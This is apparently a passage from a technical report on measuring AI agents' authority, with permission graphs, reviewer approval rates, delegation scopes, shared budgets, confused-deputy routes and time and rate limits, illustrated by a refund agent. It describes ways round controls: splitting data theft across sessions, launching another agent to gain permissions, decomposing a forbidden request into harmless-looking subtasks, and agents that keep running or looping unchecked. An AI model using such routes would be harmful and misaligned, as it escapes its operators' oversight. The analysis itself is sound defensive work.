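OpenAI's documentation for Codex describes the automatic reviewer as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The measurements support this for the assistant, which has identical results in Ask and Auto. But replacing the human reviewer with a model, the Guardian, also added an agent with some independent power. The Guardian can bring about 134 outcomes on its own, 104 of them reads, which gives it an authority of 0.457. The user's authority in Ask mode is 0.233, all of it from approving.

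OpenCode and Gemini CLI both have a planning mode, intended for working out a change before making it. OpenCode's planning mode restricts the main agent's file-editing tool but lets the agent run general commands and delegate to other agents. It reaches the same 537 outcomes as the building mode, each with a single participant. Gemini's planning mode removes the command tool, and the number of reachable outcomes falls from 552 to 76. A user who knew only that both products were in planning mode could not predict this difference.

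A single command tool can reach files, databases, network services and cloud accounts, so the number of tools an agent has is a poor guide to its authority. Chen and colleagues conclude that a control changes authority only if it closes every route to an outcome or adds a participant to the routes that remain. Restricting one tool does neither if the agent can use another to get the same result.

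In each of its other modes, Gemini can bring about the same 552 outcomes, but the user has to take part in 473 of them in Default, 382 in Auto-edit and 7 in Yolo. Turning on model review adds a second model to all but 11 outcomes, which finish before the review happens.

The average number of participants covers only the outcomes an agent can reach, so it can mislead a reader who ignores reach. Gemini's planning mode requires 1.09 participants on average and its default mode 1.86, but the lower average does not mean that planning mode is less supervised. Most of the outcomes that need approval in default mode cannot be reached in planning mode, so its average leaves them out.

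### Added agents can duplicate authority or divide it

Adding an agent duplicates existing authority if the new agent can bring about an outcome alone, and divides that authority if the outcome now requires the new agent's agreement. A diagram of the system might show two agents in both cases.

Codex's helper agents duplicate the main assistant, inheriting its permissions and approval rules, so each has an authority of 0.764 in Ask mode. The main assistant's own authority stays at 0.764 however many helpers it starts. OpenCode's Explore helper is nominally for looking through code, but it scores 0.896, the same as OpenCode's building agent. Gemini's Investigator is a partial duplicate that can bring about 69 reading outcomes alone (0.115), and Gemini's help agent can bring about nothing on the list.

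Gemini's model review divides authority between the assistant and the reviewer. In Yolo mode, turning the reviewer on lowers the assistant's score from 0.916 to 0.468, and the reviewer scores 0.450. The assistant can still bring about every outcome it could before, but it needs the reviewer's agreement for nearly all of them.

The refund agent's three helpers use the same credential and can make the same requests, so each has an authority of 0.625. Adding them does not change reach or the average number of participants, and neither would adding 300. This is a gap in the method, because a serious error by any one helper would be enough to cause harm, and the helpers can all work at once. The results need to report separately how many agents hold the same authority, even before an analyst considers longer chains of delegation.

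### The power to change the system

AuthorityLens holds the configuration fixed, so its scores don't reflect anyone's power to change it. A user who can switch Codex from Ask to Full Access still scores 0.233. The framework that Wu and colleagues published in August 2026 accounts for this kind of power. Like AuthorityLens, it looks for minimal sufficient groups, but it also counts the power to update software, recover or replace credentials, override a decision, disable a check or trigger the action in some other way.

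The analyst picks one action, such as a particular payment, and lists every known route to it, including routes that begin with a change to the system. For each route, the analyst notes whose control it requires. The analyst then removes any set of controllers that contains a smaller set sufficient for the action, leaving only the minimal groups.

Their example is a device that produces digital signatures. Party C prepares the command, and party B checks and signs it. Party A controls software updates and a maintenance mode that can also sign. The ordinary route needs both C and B, but A can produce a signature alone, so the minimal groups that can produce one are {C, B} and {A}. A diagram of the normal workflow would not include A.

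Wu and colleagues also use a different unit for counting, the trust domain, which covers everything under common control, such as components that share an administrator, an update system or a set of keys. They compare two designs for an AI agent that transfers money, each with the same four components: the agent, a policy service, a checkpoint and a connection to the ledger. In the first design, one party controls all four and can make the transfer alone. In the second, an independent party controls the checkpoint and the ledger connection, so the transfer needs both parties. Similarly, a rule that two of three managers must approve a payment provides only one independent decision if a single team can reset all three managers' credentials.

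By this standard, the refund agent and its helpers could count as one participant because they share a credential. The shop would also have to include whoever can raise the $100 limit as a participant, even though that person never issues a refund.

An action may require two independent parties even though only one of them decides whether it happens. Wu and colleagues describe a hardware module that must approve a client's document before it is signed. In one version, the module accepts any request with the right credentials and approvals, all of which the client supplies. In the other, the module also applies a condition of its own, which the client doesn't control. The minimal group is {client, module} in both versions, so it doesn't show this difference. The framework tests for it separately, by determining whether the party that a check is meant to restrain can alter, disable or avoid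 the check, or supply everything it requires.

All three authors work for Chengdu Havenlon Security Technology, which funded the work, and their longest example is the company's own signing system. Their analysis isn't especially flattering to the company, because the ordinary route requires five trust domains, but only three once they include a power to reconfigure the system. Outsiders can't check this result because the source code and design documents are not public. The other cases are constructed examples, which Wu and colleagues present as demonstrations, not tests of deployed systems. The framework is most useful as a list of powers that an analyst might otherwise forget, though they acknowledge that it can't guarantee finding hidden ones.

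### Who chooses the list, and how much each entry counts

Every AuthorityLens score depends on a chosen list of outcomes. Codex with Full Access scores 1.000 because it reaches all 599 outcomes on the current list, and any unlisted outcomes it could also reach would not change its score. The list suits coding agents, and a bank or a hospital would need a different one. All but 13 of the current list's outcomes are for computers running Linux, and 62 concern applications and business records.

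The starting conditions also affect the result. If an outcome involves a cloud server, the test environment includes whatever account and login the outcome requires. A company whose agents have no cloud login would find that they could bring about fewer outcomes, even with the same product and settings.

Chen and colleagues weight every outcome equally, which they describe as a convention for comparison and not a claim about harm. In their catalogue, returning a line's characters in reverse order counts as much as removing someone's only access to a code repository. The catalogue has 28 entries for text queries and computation and 8 for authentication, trust and scoped access, so the first group has three and a half times as much influence on the total.

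Equal weighting also makes the difference between Codex's modes look smaller than it may be. One of the two outcomes that only Full Access reaches is changing an account's password, which some companies would consider more important than most of the list. The method allows unequal weights that add up to 1, and reach is then the total weight of the reachable outcomes. If an analyst gave the password change a tenth of the weight and spread the rest evenly, reach would drop from 0.997 to about 0.90 in Ask mode and stay at 1 in Full Access.

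Splitting an entry has the same effect as changing its weight, so a vendor could raise or lower a product's score by dividing one outcome into ten similar ones. The list and weights should therefore be settled before anyone sees the results, preferably by someone with no stake in the results. Chen and colleagues publish their whole catalogue, so readers can at least see which outcomes the score counts.

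### Missed routes

An analyst may overlook a route to an outcome. Adding the missing route may let more groups bring about the outcome, but it can't take that ability away from a group that already had it. The measured reach is therefore a lower bound, and the measured number of participants needed for each outcome is an upper bound. The average number of participants can be wrong in either direction. For example, it may rise if the analyst finds a route that needs three people to an outcome that had seemed impossible. A participant's measured authority can also rise or fall, because a new route may give one participant more power and make another unnecessary.

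The refund agent's manager is a simple example. The agent has no total limit, so if nothing else stops repeated refunds to the same customer, it can send that customer $500 in five refunds of $100 without approval. The analyst had assumed that $500 could reach a customer only through one large refund, which needs approval. In that case, the agent's authority rises from 0.625 to 0.75, the manager's falls from 0.125 to zero, and the average number of participants drops from 1.33 to 1. The approval rule still exists, and the manager may still believe that it protects the shop from large losses.

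In AuthorityLens, a "yes" is reliable because it rests on a successful run, but a "no" means only that the analysts found no route that worked. In Miller's bounds, by contrast, only a "no" is reliable. When the two methods are combined, an outcome with a demonstrated route is certainly within reach, an outcome outside Miller's bounds is certainly not, and the rest need more investigation.

### Reviewers who approve nearly everything

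AuthorityLens counts a reviewer as one participant, no matter how careful the reviewer is. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission requests. OpenAI reports that Codex's automatic reviewer approves around 99% of the small fraction of actions that reach it. High approval rates don't prove that a reviewer is careless, because most requests may be harmless. Anthropic therefore commissioned a test in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary requests. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while an automated check stopped 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was reporting on its own product and arguing for the automated check, but a reviewer who lets through about six in seven dangerous commands provides only weak protection as a second participant.

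A third participant may add even less. In the same test, people stopped only six commands that the automated check had allowed. Requiring both to approve each command would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%, while AuthorityLens would have counted one more participant. Wu and colleagues similarly warn against treating the size of a group as a safety score, since its members may collude or fail for the same reason.

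One remedy is to calculate the agent's authority twice, once with the reviewer as a real participant and once assuming the reviewer approves everything. For Codex in Ask mode, the assistant's authority is 0.764 in the first calculation. In the second, the assistant can bring about all 597 reachable outcomes alone, and its authority is 597/599, or 0.997.

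## Tracing authority through other agents and systems

An analyst who looks for routes to an outcome one at a time will probably miss some, especially those that pass through systems the agent doesn't use directly. A more systematic method is to draw everything the agent connects to as a graph, then follow the connections outwards.

### Drawing the graph

Each agent, person, credential, tool, data store and automated process is a node in the graph. The analyst draws an arrow from one node to another if whoever controls the first can use, change or instruct the second. A credential needs its own node, with arrows to everything it opens, because any agent that obtains it, by whatever means, gains the same access.

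Some connections are easy to overlook. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) connects two agents whenever one can write to a resource that the other reads, even if nobody meant them to work together. If two agents can talk to each other directly, the connection runs both ways, since a helper's answer can carry instructions back to the agent that asked. The paper also counts approval rights, because an agent that can't open a database may still be able to approve someone else's access to it.

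*FAVA* (2026), a system that checks agents' actions against a permission graph, stores the evidence for each arrow in the graph and whether it comes from observation, policy or inference. Recording this is useful in a manual audit too, because colleagues can then challenge a doubtful arrow without redrawing the rest.

Data flow needs a separate graph. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* distinguishes the graph of who passed authority to whom from the graph of where information comes from and where it can go. A mailbox belongs in the authority graph because the agent may read it, and in the data graph because it is a source of text written by strangers. To look for leaks, the analyst starts at a confidential store in the data graph and checks whether any path ends at a channel out of the company. *FAVA* automates such checks with rules, including one that forbids sending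 data over the network if a secret can reach the sending tool.

### Computing what an agent can reach

Once the authority graph exists, the calculation is short:

1. Put the agent in a set.
2. Add every node that an arrow from the set points to.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing new.

A computer needs to follow each arrow only once, so tracing even a large company's graph takes little time. For example, a coding agent's permission record might have a single entry, "may write to the code repository".

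| Arrow from | Arrow to | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | Code repository | The agent has write permission |
| Code repository | Build process | Every change starts a build |
| Build process | Deployment credential | The process uses it to install new versions |
| Deployment credential | Live server | The server accepts the credential |
| Live server | Customer database | The application reads and writes customer records |

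The agent reaches the customer database in five steps, although it has no credential for the server or the database. It only has to write code that copies or deletes records and let the build process install that code.

If a person has to approve each deployment, the deployment node should join the set only when both the build process and the approver are already in it. The calculation then shows what the agent can do unaided if the starting set contains only the agent, and what it can do with approval if the starting set also contains the approver.

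Parisel calls the result for a group of agents "effective autonomy", which covers an agent's own actions and those of every agent it can influence. Shi and colleagues describe a similar measure of blast radius, meaning the systems, data and people that an agent's error or misuse could affect. Their measure counts the resources a subject can reach in a permission graph.

Parisel's graph leaves out connections that span less of the organisation than a threshold the company chooses. This may suit a security team with limited time, but an analyst measuring authority should set the threshold to zero, because a connection between two agents in the same department may look minor and still be the first step on a route to the payroll.

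An arrow shows that influence is possible, but Parisel warns that it is not evidence of an actual data flow or of command over the other agent. The computed reach is therefore a safe overestimate, like Miller's topology-based bound, but only if the graph contains every connection. Keeping the graph complete is hard because, as *Overlaying Governance* (2026) points out, delegations and their scopes can change while the agents are running. If an agent may start others, the graph also needs nodes for the agents it could start.

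### The confused deputy

The coding agent gets its access to the database through a more privileged system that acts on the agent's input. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, after an incident at the computing company Tymshare that Hardy (1988) described in *The Confused Deputy*.

Tymshare's customers shared a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a machine can run. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Customers could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one customer learned the name of the billing file and gave that. The operating system checked that the compiler could write there and let it overwrite the billing records, even though the customer had no permission to touch that file.

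Hardy traced the failure to a compiler that "runs with authority stemming from two sources", the customer and its own licence, and that had no way to specify which one to use. Tymshare added a way to switch between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two sources. Hardy preferred to have the customer give the compiler access to the output file itself, instead of the file's name. The compiler would then receive the file and the permission together, as *cat* does when the shell opens a file for it.

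An indirect path from a user to a resource on a permission graph is a warning sign if the user has no direct arrow to that resource. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) describes a graph in which user A has an arrow to A's calendar but not to B's, while the agent that serves them has its own arrows. If the agent can open both calendars, A may be able to read B's by asking the agent. The refund agent creates the same risk with every customer who writes to it, because the agent is allowed to read all of the shop's customer records and the customers are not.

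According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), developers generally don't train models to question the authority behind an instruction, so an agent tends to assume that a request from another agent is authorized. The framework also describes how an agent that lacks a permission can configure and launch another agent that has it. An analyst should therefore treat the right to configure and launch agents as a route to every permission a new agent could receive.

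### Effects that continue without the agent

Automated processes can continue an agent's work after the agent has stopped. Once the coding agent has changed the repository, withdrawing the agent's credential doesn't stop the build process from installing the change, because that process uses its own credential. Similarly, if the shop's stock system ordered a replacement whenever an item was refunded as broken, a night of false refunds by the refund agent would also cause the system to order many kettles the shop didn't need.

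Agents can keep running after somebody terminates the supervising agent that delegated to them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls these orphaned instances. An analyst can find this risk by deleting the supervising agent's node and checking which processes would still have what they need to continue.

A loop in the graph matters even if it adds no new access. *Agent Contracts* (2026) describes four research agents that an engineering team deployed in late 2025. Two of them began asking each other for clarification and continued for eleven days. The team found out from a $47,000 bill. Neither agent had gained new access, but the system had no stopping condition, budget or cost monitoring, so nothing limited how often they could use the access they had.

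### Narrowing authority at each handover

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, turns the rule that a delegate may pass on no more authority than it holds into a calculation, for a chain that starts with a person and continues through a main agent and its helpers. Each participant has a scope with four parts:

S = (R, A, D, X)

R is the set of resources it may use, A the kinds of action it may take, D the classes of data it may handle, and X the combinations of actions it may not use in the same session. A handover combines the sender's scope with the scope of the recipient's role:

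S<sub>1</sub> ⊓ S<sub>2</sub> = (R<sub>1</sub> ∩ R<sub>2</sub>, A<sub>1</sub> ∩ A<sub>2</sub>, D<sub>1</sub> ∩ D<sub>2</sub>, X<sub>1</sub> ∪ X<sub>2</sub>)

When one agent delegates to another, the recipient keeps access to a resource, action or data class only if both agents' scopes allow it, and every prohibition in either scope applies. Suppose the main agent may read and edit invoices and contracts, and the helper's role allows it to read and delete invoices and calendars. After the handover, the helper may only read invoices. It can't delete them, because the main agent had no right to delete anything.

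Software outside the model computes the new scope, so a manipulated agent can't widen it by producing different text. The same software tracks six limits, which the person's session sets at the start and which can only stay the same or fall along the chain:

- the depth of delegation, meaning how many handovers may follow one another
- cumulative blast radius, which adds up a score for the resources the agents use
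- irreversible effects
- the sensitivity of the data
- combinations across different domains
- computing cost

The depth of delegation matters because helpers can multiply quickly. An agent that starts three helpers makes a group of four. If each helper could start three more, the group would grow to thirteen.

### Why reach cannot grow along a chain

Muruaga proves that no participant in such a chain can reach a resource that the previous one could not. Call the participants p<sub>0</sub>, p<sub>1</sub>, p<sub>2</sub> and so on, starting with the person. Each resource *r* has a score, blast(r), between 0 and 1. Each participant has a ceiling β<sub>max</sub> on the total score and a record β<sub>consumed</sub> of how much of it is gone. What participant p<sub>i</sub> can reach is:

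Reach(p<sub>i</sub>) = the resources *r* in R(p<sub>i</sub>) with blast(r) ≤ β<sub>max</sub>(p<sub>i</sub>) − β<sub>consumed</sub>(p<sub>i</sub>)

A resource has to pass two tests, which are being in scope and costing no more than the remaining budget. The proof compares a participant with the one before it:

1. The handover intersects their resources, so everything in R(p<sub>i</sub>) is also in R(p<sub>i−1</sub>).
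2. Ceilings never rise, so β<sub>max</sub>(p<sub>i</sub>) ≤ β<sub>max</sub>(p<sub>i−1</sub>).
3. The recipient inherits what the sender has already consumed and can only add to it, so β<sub>consumed</sub>(p<sub>i</sub>) ≥ β<sub>consumed</sub>(p<sub>i−1</sub>).
4. Steps 2 and 3 together mean that p<sub>i</sub> has no more budget left than p<sub>i−1</sub>.
5. Any resource that passes both tests for p<sub>i</sub> therefore passes both for p<sub>i−1</sub>, which gives Reach(p<sub>i</sub>) ⊆ Reach(p<sub>i−1</sub>).

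The same comparison applies at every handover, so reach can't grow anywhere along the chain. An attacker who takes over a helper at the fourth handover can reach only what that position allows.

The theorem holds even when reach does not shrink. The refund agent's helpers, for example, have all of its permissions, so the intersection of their scopes is the scope they started with.

It also depends on accurate records of consumption. If the main agent keeps acting after handing over work, its consumption rises, and the consumption recorded for the helper must rise with it. Otherwise step 3 fails, and the helper may have more budget left than the agent that created it.

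The scores come from human judgement. Muruaga's illustrative values are 0.14 for a calendar entry, 0.72 for a customer's personal record and 0.88 for a production database. A conservative default multiplies the ceiling by 0.7 at each handover. If the main agent starts with a ceiling of 1 and has consumed nothing, its helper gets 0.7 and can't touch the customer record. If somebody had scored the record at 0.69, the helper could use it. The theorem is true in both cases because it requires only that everyone in the chain uses the same scores. Whether the bound reflects real harm depends on how well people chose those scores.

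### Whether parallel helpers can spend the same budget

The theorem covers a single chain from sender to recipient, but agents often start several helpers at once. Suppose the main agent has a ceiling of 1 and has consumed 0.2, which leaves 0.8. It starts three helpers, each with the default ceiling of 0.7 and an inherited consumption of 0.2, so each has 0.5 left. Each helper has less left than the main agent, as the theorem requires, but together the three can consume 1.5, nearly twice the main agent's remaining 0.8.

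Separate records would therefore allow parallel helpers to each spend the same remaining budget. An implementation could prevent this by charging all agents' spending to a single counter, and Muruaga does require software outside the agents to update consumption before each action. But the proof requires only that each helper inherits its parent's record, and it doesn't mention what the helper's siblings spend. The paper explicitly requires one-at-a-time checks only for prohibited combinations. Wei and Xiong, who reviewed 55 related systems, also identify the gap in *Bounded Agents* as the lack of a guarantee that checking a shared limit and spending from it happen as one indivisible step.

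Narrower permissions don't solve the problem when agents share a budget. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) points out that two helpers can hold the same narrow permission when only one unit of budget is left, and nothing in the permission determines which of them may use it. Signing the permission doesn't solve this either. *Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), a draft internet standard, notes that a signed token alone can't enforce a shared budget across several copies of a service.

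One solution is to divide the budget in advance. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) requires the budgets of simultaneous helpers to add up to no more than their parent has left. Another is a shared ledger that reserves an amount before each action. For a ledger, Wei and Xiong prove that spending can't exceed the budget B, however many helpers there are, because the ledger accepts a new reservation only if this remains true:

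reserved + spent ≤ B

The refund agent can issue 60 refunds of $100 an hour, or $6,000, and each of its three helpers can do the same. AuthorityLens gives the same scores with or without the helpers, although including them may quadruple the money at stake to $24,000 an hour. All figures are illustrative.

| How the shop applies the limit of 60 refunds an hour | Refunds per hour | Most the agents can pay out per hour |
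|---|---|---|
| To each of the four agents separately | 240 | $24,000 |
| Divided in advance, 15 for each agent | 60 | $6,000 |
| To all four together, through one shared counter | 60 | $6,000 |

An analyst can tell which row applies by checking where the limit is enforced. If each agent's own software counts refunds, there are four counts and the total is $24,000. If the payment service counts refunds by credential, the four agents share one count because they share one credential. Giving each helper its own credential is good practice for accountability, but in the second case it would raise the total to $24,000 unless the shop also added a joint limit.

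Dividing the budget among agents lets each one continue when it can't contact the others, but an idle agent's share goes unused. A shared counter avoids that waste but needs a working connection. Zhu and Wang prove that this trade-off is unavoidable, because if the network splits, the two sides can't both safely be free to spend the same unallocated unit.

Even a correctly divided budget can be overspent if an agent loses contact in the middle of a payment. In Zhu and Wang's example, a budget covers two payments, and agents A and B are allowed one each. B makes its payment. A sends a payment request but never receives the reply, so the controlling software assumes A has failed and returns A's allowance to the parent. B receives that allowance and spends it. Then A's payment goes through, making three payments on a budget of two. Zhu and Wang propose counting an allowance as spent until there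 is reliable evidence that the payment did not happen, however long that takes. They tested the rule with model checking, which searches every state of a small model, and with two processes that they deliberately crashed, but not in a deployed system.

Per-task limits leave a similar gap at the level of the whole goal. Wei and Xiong show that when a goal is split into *n* tasks, each with a fresh budget B, the total can reach nB. The shop would need a limit that covers all of the agent's sessions, because otherwise restarting the agent would reset the limit.

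### Composition

Authority can also grow through composition, when an agent combines permitted actions, such as reading a confidential file and then emailing it out of the company. The set X in Muruaga's scopes addresses this by listing prohibited pairs of action types. Software outside the agents records the types of action taken in a session and refuses any action that would complete a prohibited pair. If X includes at least one pair that each forbidden outcome requires, and the software checks requests one at a time, no permitted sequence can produce a forbidden outcome.

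Prohibiting a pair of actions is sometimes not enough. An agent barred from combining a file read with an external email could still read the file, write its contents somewhere else and send the copy through an internal message. Muruaga therefore also allows longer sequences to be prohibited.

Muruaga evaluated the full scheme on 3,154 instances, mostly from public collections of attacks on agents.

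| Test | Instances | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chains of two to eight handovers | 99 | All decisions were as expected |
| InjecAgent, data theft | 544 | Attack success fell from 100% to 0% |
| InjecAgent, direct harm | 510 | Attack success fell from 100% to 60.4% |
| Agent Security Bench | 400 | Attack success fell from 100% to 15% |
| AgentDojo, with the attacker's call inserted | 609 | Data theft fell from 75–100% to 0%; 18 attacks of other kinds succeeded |
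| AgentDojo, completion of the user's task | 949 | Completion fell by 8.6 or 13.9 percentage points |
| Muruaga's own attacks and controls | 43 | Blocked 23 of 24 attack variants |

The starting rates are 100% because the method assumes the model has already agreed to make the attacker's call, which is a sensible way to test the checks separately from the model's judgement. In the AgentDojo attack test, Muruaga inserted the call after the first legitimate one, so the results don't cover an attacker who mixes good and bad calls over a long session or adapts to refusals. The one variant in the last row that got through split its reading and sending between two sessions, and the software keeps a separate history for each session.

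Protection against data theft depends on a complete list of prohibited combinations. When Muruaga removed a single pair from the list, the success rate of data theft in InjecAgent rose from 0% to 39.9%. The direct-harm attacks that still succeeded needed only one permitted action, so there was no combination to prohibit. Sending a $100 refund to the wrong person, for example, takes only one permitted action.

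Task completion fell by 13.9 percentage points when the software refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when the test simulated a person approving those actions. In the banking tasks, the stricter setting reduced completion from 68.8% to 50.0%. The checks took at most 0.24 milliseconds in 99% of cases on an otherwise idle laptop.

The refund agent has to read customer records and email customers, so prohibiting that pair would interfere with its job. *Bounded Agents* allows the declared task to exempt a pair, but the exemption would also let the agent email one customer's record to another customer. To prevent that, the shop has to check the recipient and content of each message, which the scheme leaves to other software.

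### Authorization propagation

Agents' authority can exceed what people intended through ordinary work as well as inserted attacks. In *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Tallam (2026) uses "authorization propagation" for the problem of keeping permissions valid as agents delegate tasks, retrieve data and combine results. Tallam divides the problem into transitive delegation, inference from combined data, and validity over time, and argues that all three would remain even if no agent could be tricked.

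Transitive delegation concerns whose authority a helper should have. If every helper inherits the full authority of the person who started the work, most will have far more than they need, but helpers that use only their own accounts may be unable to finish the work. In Tallam's example, an analyst asks for a summary of liabilities that could change a company's valuation. The retrieval agent is allowed to read the main collection of deal documents but not a committee's restricted workspace, which contains an important memo. The agents may give the analyst a summary that leaves out the memo, but they shouldn't present it as complete.

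Inference from combined data occurs when permitted pieces of information together reveal something that none reveals alone. Narrowing each helper's scope doesn't prevent it, because two helpers with entirely separate permissions can report to a third agent, and the combined fact isn't in the graph until that agent infers it. Tallam cites an attack that splits a request into subtasks that look harmless but together violate policy. It succeeded 71% of the time across 14 business scenarios. The general problem remains unsolved, but software that tracks which results depend on which data can help. In another study Tallam cites, such tracking raised policy compliance from 48% to 93%.

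Permissions can change while agents are working, so it matters when a system checks authority. It can check when the work starts, at each access, or before it delivers the result. Checking only at the start is simple but lets agents keep using access they have since lost. Checking at each access prevents this but may stop a job halfway. Checking before delivery can keep the result from the wrong person, but by then the agents may have done the work for nothing.

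Many systems rely on tokens that expire after a fixed time, which is riskier the faster an agent works. An agent that makes *v* requests an hour with a token valid for *T* hours can make up to v × T requests after somebody withdraws its permission. Tallam describes work by Parakhin that limits the number of uses instead, so that a faster agent cannot make more requests. In Parakhin's comparison, this reduced unauthorised operations by a factor of 120.

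Tallam also reports a failure from a commercial AI platform that involved no attacker. The platform was supposed to confine each user's session to one workspace. When it failed to connect a session to its workspace, it silently fell back to a general login, and later requests reached resources outside that workspace. The engineers changed the software to refuse the request when the connection fails.

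## Measuring how long authority lasts and how many actions it allows

A graph of routes shows which outcomes an agent can reach, but not how often it can reach them. An agent that can pay one customer $100 can usually pay another a minute later. The total harm therefore depends on how long the agent keeps going and how many actions it can take in that time.

### Five durations

People who ask how long an agent's authority lasts may have any of five durations in mind.

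| Duration | Begins when | Ends when | Harm it limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential lifetime | Somebody issues the credential | Services stop accepting it | Misuse that nobody notices, including use of a stolen copy |
| Lifetime of a stored approval | A person approves an action | The agent has to ask again | Actions the person would no longer approve |
| Unattended running time | The last person stops watching | Somebody looks again | Mistakes that anyone would recognise on sight |
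| Detection time | Harmful action starts | Somebody notices it | Harm that builds up unseen |
| Stopping time | Somebody decides to stop the agent | The agent stops acting | Harm after the alarm |

The credential lifetime is the easiest to find because it usually appears in the settings. The refund agent's credential is valid for 30 days. If nobody notices anything wrong, the agent can misuse it until it expires, and so can a thief with a copy. The agent runs for only ten hours a night, but the thief can use the copy at any time. The expiry date limits how long access lasts only if somebody has to decide to renew the credential, because automatic renewal can extend access indefinitely.

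When a person approves an action, the software around the agent may store the approval and apply it to later requests of the same kind. Replacing the credential doesn't necessarily clear stored approvals, since they may be kept in a different place. The refund agent has no stored approvals because its refunds of up to $100 don't need approval.

The refund agent runs unattended for ten hours a night. A refund to someone who never bought anything would look wrong to any employee, but no employee will see it before morning. Logs record how long an agent has run alone so far (Anthropic has published such data for its coding agent), but an agent without a time-out may run longer in the future.

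Detection time can be much shorter or much longer than that. An alarm for unusual refunds might alert the manager within minutes. Refunds that go to the right customers but are slightly too large might go unnoticed until someone does the monthly accounts. Even a person watching the agent won't always catch a problem immediately, since most of Anthropic's testers let a clearly dangerous command through.

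An agent's actions may continue after it is told to stop. Some requests may already be in a queue, and helper agents may carry on after the main agent has stopped. Withdrawing the agent's credential may not help if the payment service checks only the expiry date. Stopping time is easy to forget because people tend to assume that a stop is immediate. At a steady one refund a minute, every 15 minutes of delay can cost the shop $1,500.

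Several of these durations combine into the time available for harm. Let L be the time left on the credential, D the detection time, J the time people take to decide what to do, and S the stopping time. If the agent has one credential and can't renew it, it can do harm for at most:

T = min(L, D + J + S)

Suppose the refund agent starts overpaying at the beginning of the night. The manager notices after two hours, then takes 30 minutes to work out what is happening and another 15 to stop the agent. T is then 2.75 hours, enough for 165 refunds, or $16,500. These figures are illustrative, like all the others for this agent. Cutting the credential's lifetime from 30 days to a week would not reduce this loss. A credential that expired after an hour would limit the loss to $6,000, but somebody would have to renew it every hour of the night.

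An analyst can read L in the settings but has to run tests to measure the other quantities. The shop could plant a wrong refund to a test account and time how long staff take to notice it. It could then order a stop and count the refunds that still go through. A single drill on a quiet afternoon will probably give too favorable a result, so it is worth repeating the drill at night and using the slowest response.

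### Why METR's time horizon measures none of them

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes a widely quoted "time horizon" for each model, in minutes or hours, on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. This is the length of task, in human working time, that the model would complete with a given probability, usually 50%. It doesn't belong in the table because it doesn't measure how long an agent's authority lasts.

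To calculate an AI agent's 50% time horizon, METR pays skilled professionals to do most of its tasks, which mainly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has the agent attempt each task six times. Finally, it fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a task takes humans, and finds the human time at which that chance is 50%.

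METR says the time horizon does not measure how long an agent can act autonomously. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a task that takes a person two hours in much less time. An agent can also run for far longer than its horizon. METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. By the same reasoning, if a person needs five minutes to handle a refund, the refund agent's night of work is a five-minute task done 600 times, and a model with a very short horizon could keep doing it for ten hours.

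The other durations depend even less on the horizon. If the shop switched to a model with twice the horizon, the credential would still expire after 30 days and the manager would still arrive in the morning. A longer horizon matters more for scope, since a more skilled agent may be able to reach an outcome by a route that takes many difficult steps.

The horizon has become hard to measure. METR gave the 2025 model GPT-5 a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. In May 2026 it warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its set of tasks, so 16 hours is a limit of the test, not a score for any model. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements that November. The update added tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains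 Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The same article repeats a remark from *MIT Technology Review* that readers had often misinterpreted the original chart.

### From time to a number of actions

The number of actions an agent can take is its rate multiplied by its time, unless some other limit applies first. Let r be the highest rate the surrounding software allows, T the time available, K any limit on the number of actions, M any budget, and a the amount each action spends. Then:

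N = min(r × T, K, M / a)

The refund agent has a rate limit of 60 refunds an hour but no K and no M. In one night it can therefore issue 60 × 10 = 600 refunds. At the permitted maximum for each refund, the money at stake is:

60 × $100 × 10 = $60,000

That is 600 times the nominal $100. Over the credential's 30 days, the maximum is $1.8 million, and nothing in the agent's settings prevents this.

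The rate in the formula must be a limit that software enforces. If 60 refunds an hour were only the current model's usual pace, a faster model would increase the agent's authority without any change to its permissions. Even with an enforced limit, a service that resets its counter on the hour would accept 60 refunds just before nine o'clock and 60 more just after, which is $12,000 in a couple of minutes. Someone who had planned on one refund a minute would have much less time to react than they expected.

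Now suppose the shop adds a total limit of $2,000 in any 24 hours.

| Rules in force | Most in one refund | Most in one night | Most in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 a refund and 60 refunds an hour | $100 | $60,000 | $1,800,000 |
| The same, with a total of $2,000 in any 24 hours | $100 | $2,000 | $60,000 |

The agent can now issue only 20 full-sized refunds in a night, which takes 20 minutes at one a minute. This limit cuts the most it can pay out in a night by a factor of 30, so a month of unnoticed misuse costs no more than a single night did before. Detection time also affects the loss much less, because the agent can pay out at most $2,000 whether the manager notices after 20 minutes or after ten hours.

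How much the agent can spend in one night depends on how the rule is worded. If the total resets at midnight, the agent can spend $2,000 before midnight and $2,000 after, for a total of $4,000. A limit on money also doesn't limit the number of mistakes, since the agent could still issue 600 refunds of about $3.33 each. The agent could also read every customer record it can open and email them to strangers without spending a dollar, so the shop needs separate limits on records and messages.

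A total limit can also delay genuine refunds. If 25 customers have genuine claims for $100 on the same night, five have to wait. A fault that used up the total in the first 20 minutes would delay every genuine refund until the next night. The shop could let the manager raise the total on busy nights. The manager would then be a necessary participant in any larger payout, as long as they examine the request rather than simply approve it.

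### The chance of at least one error

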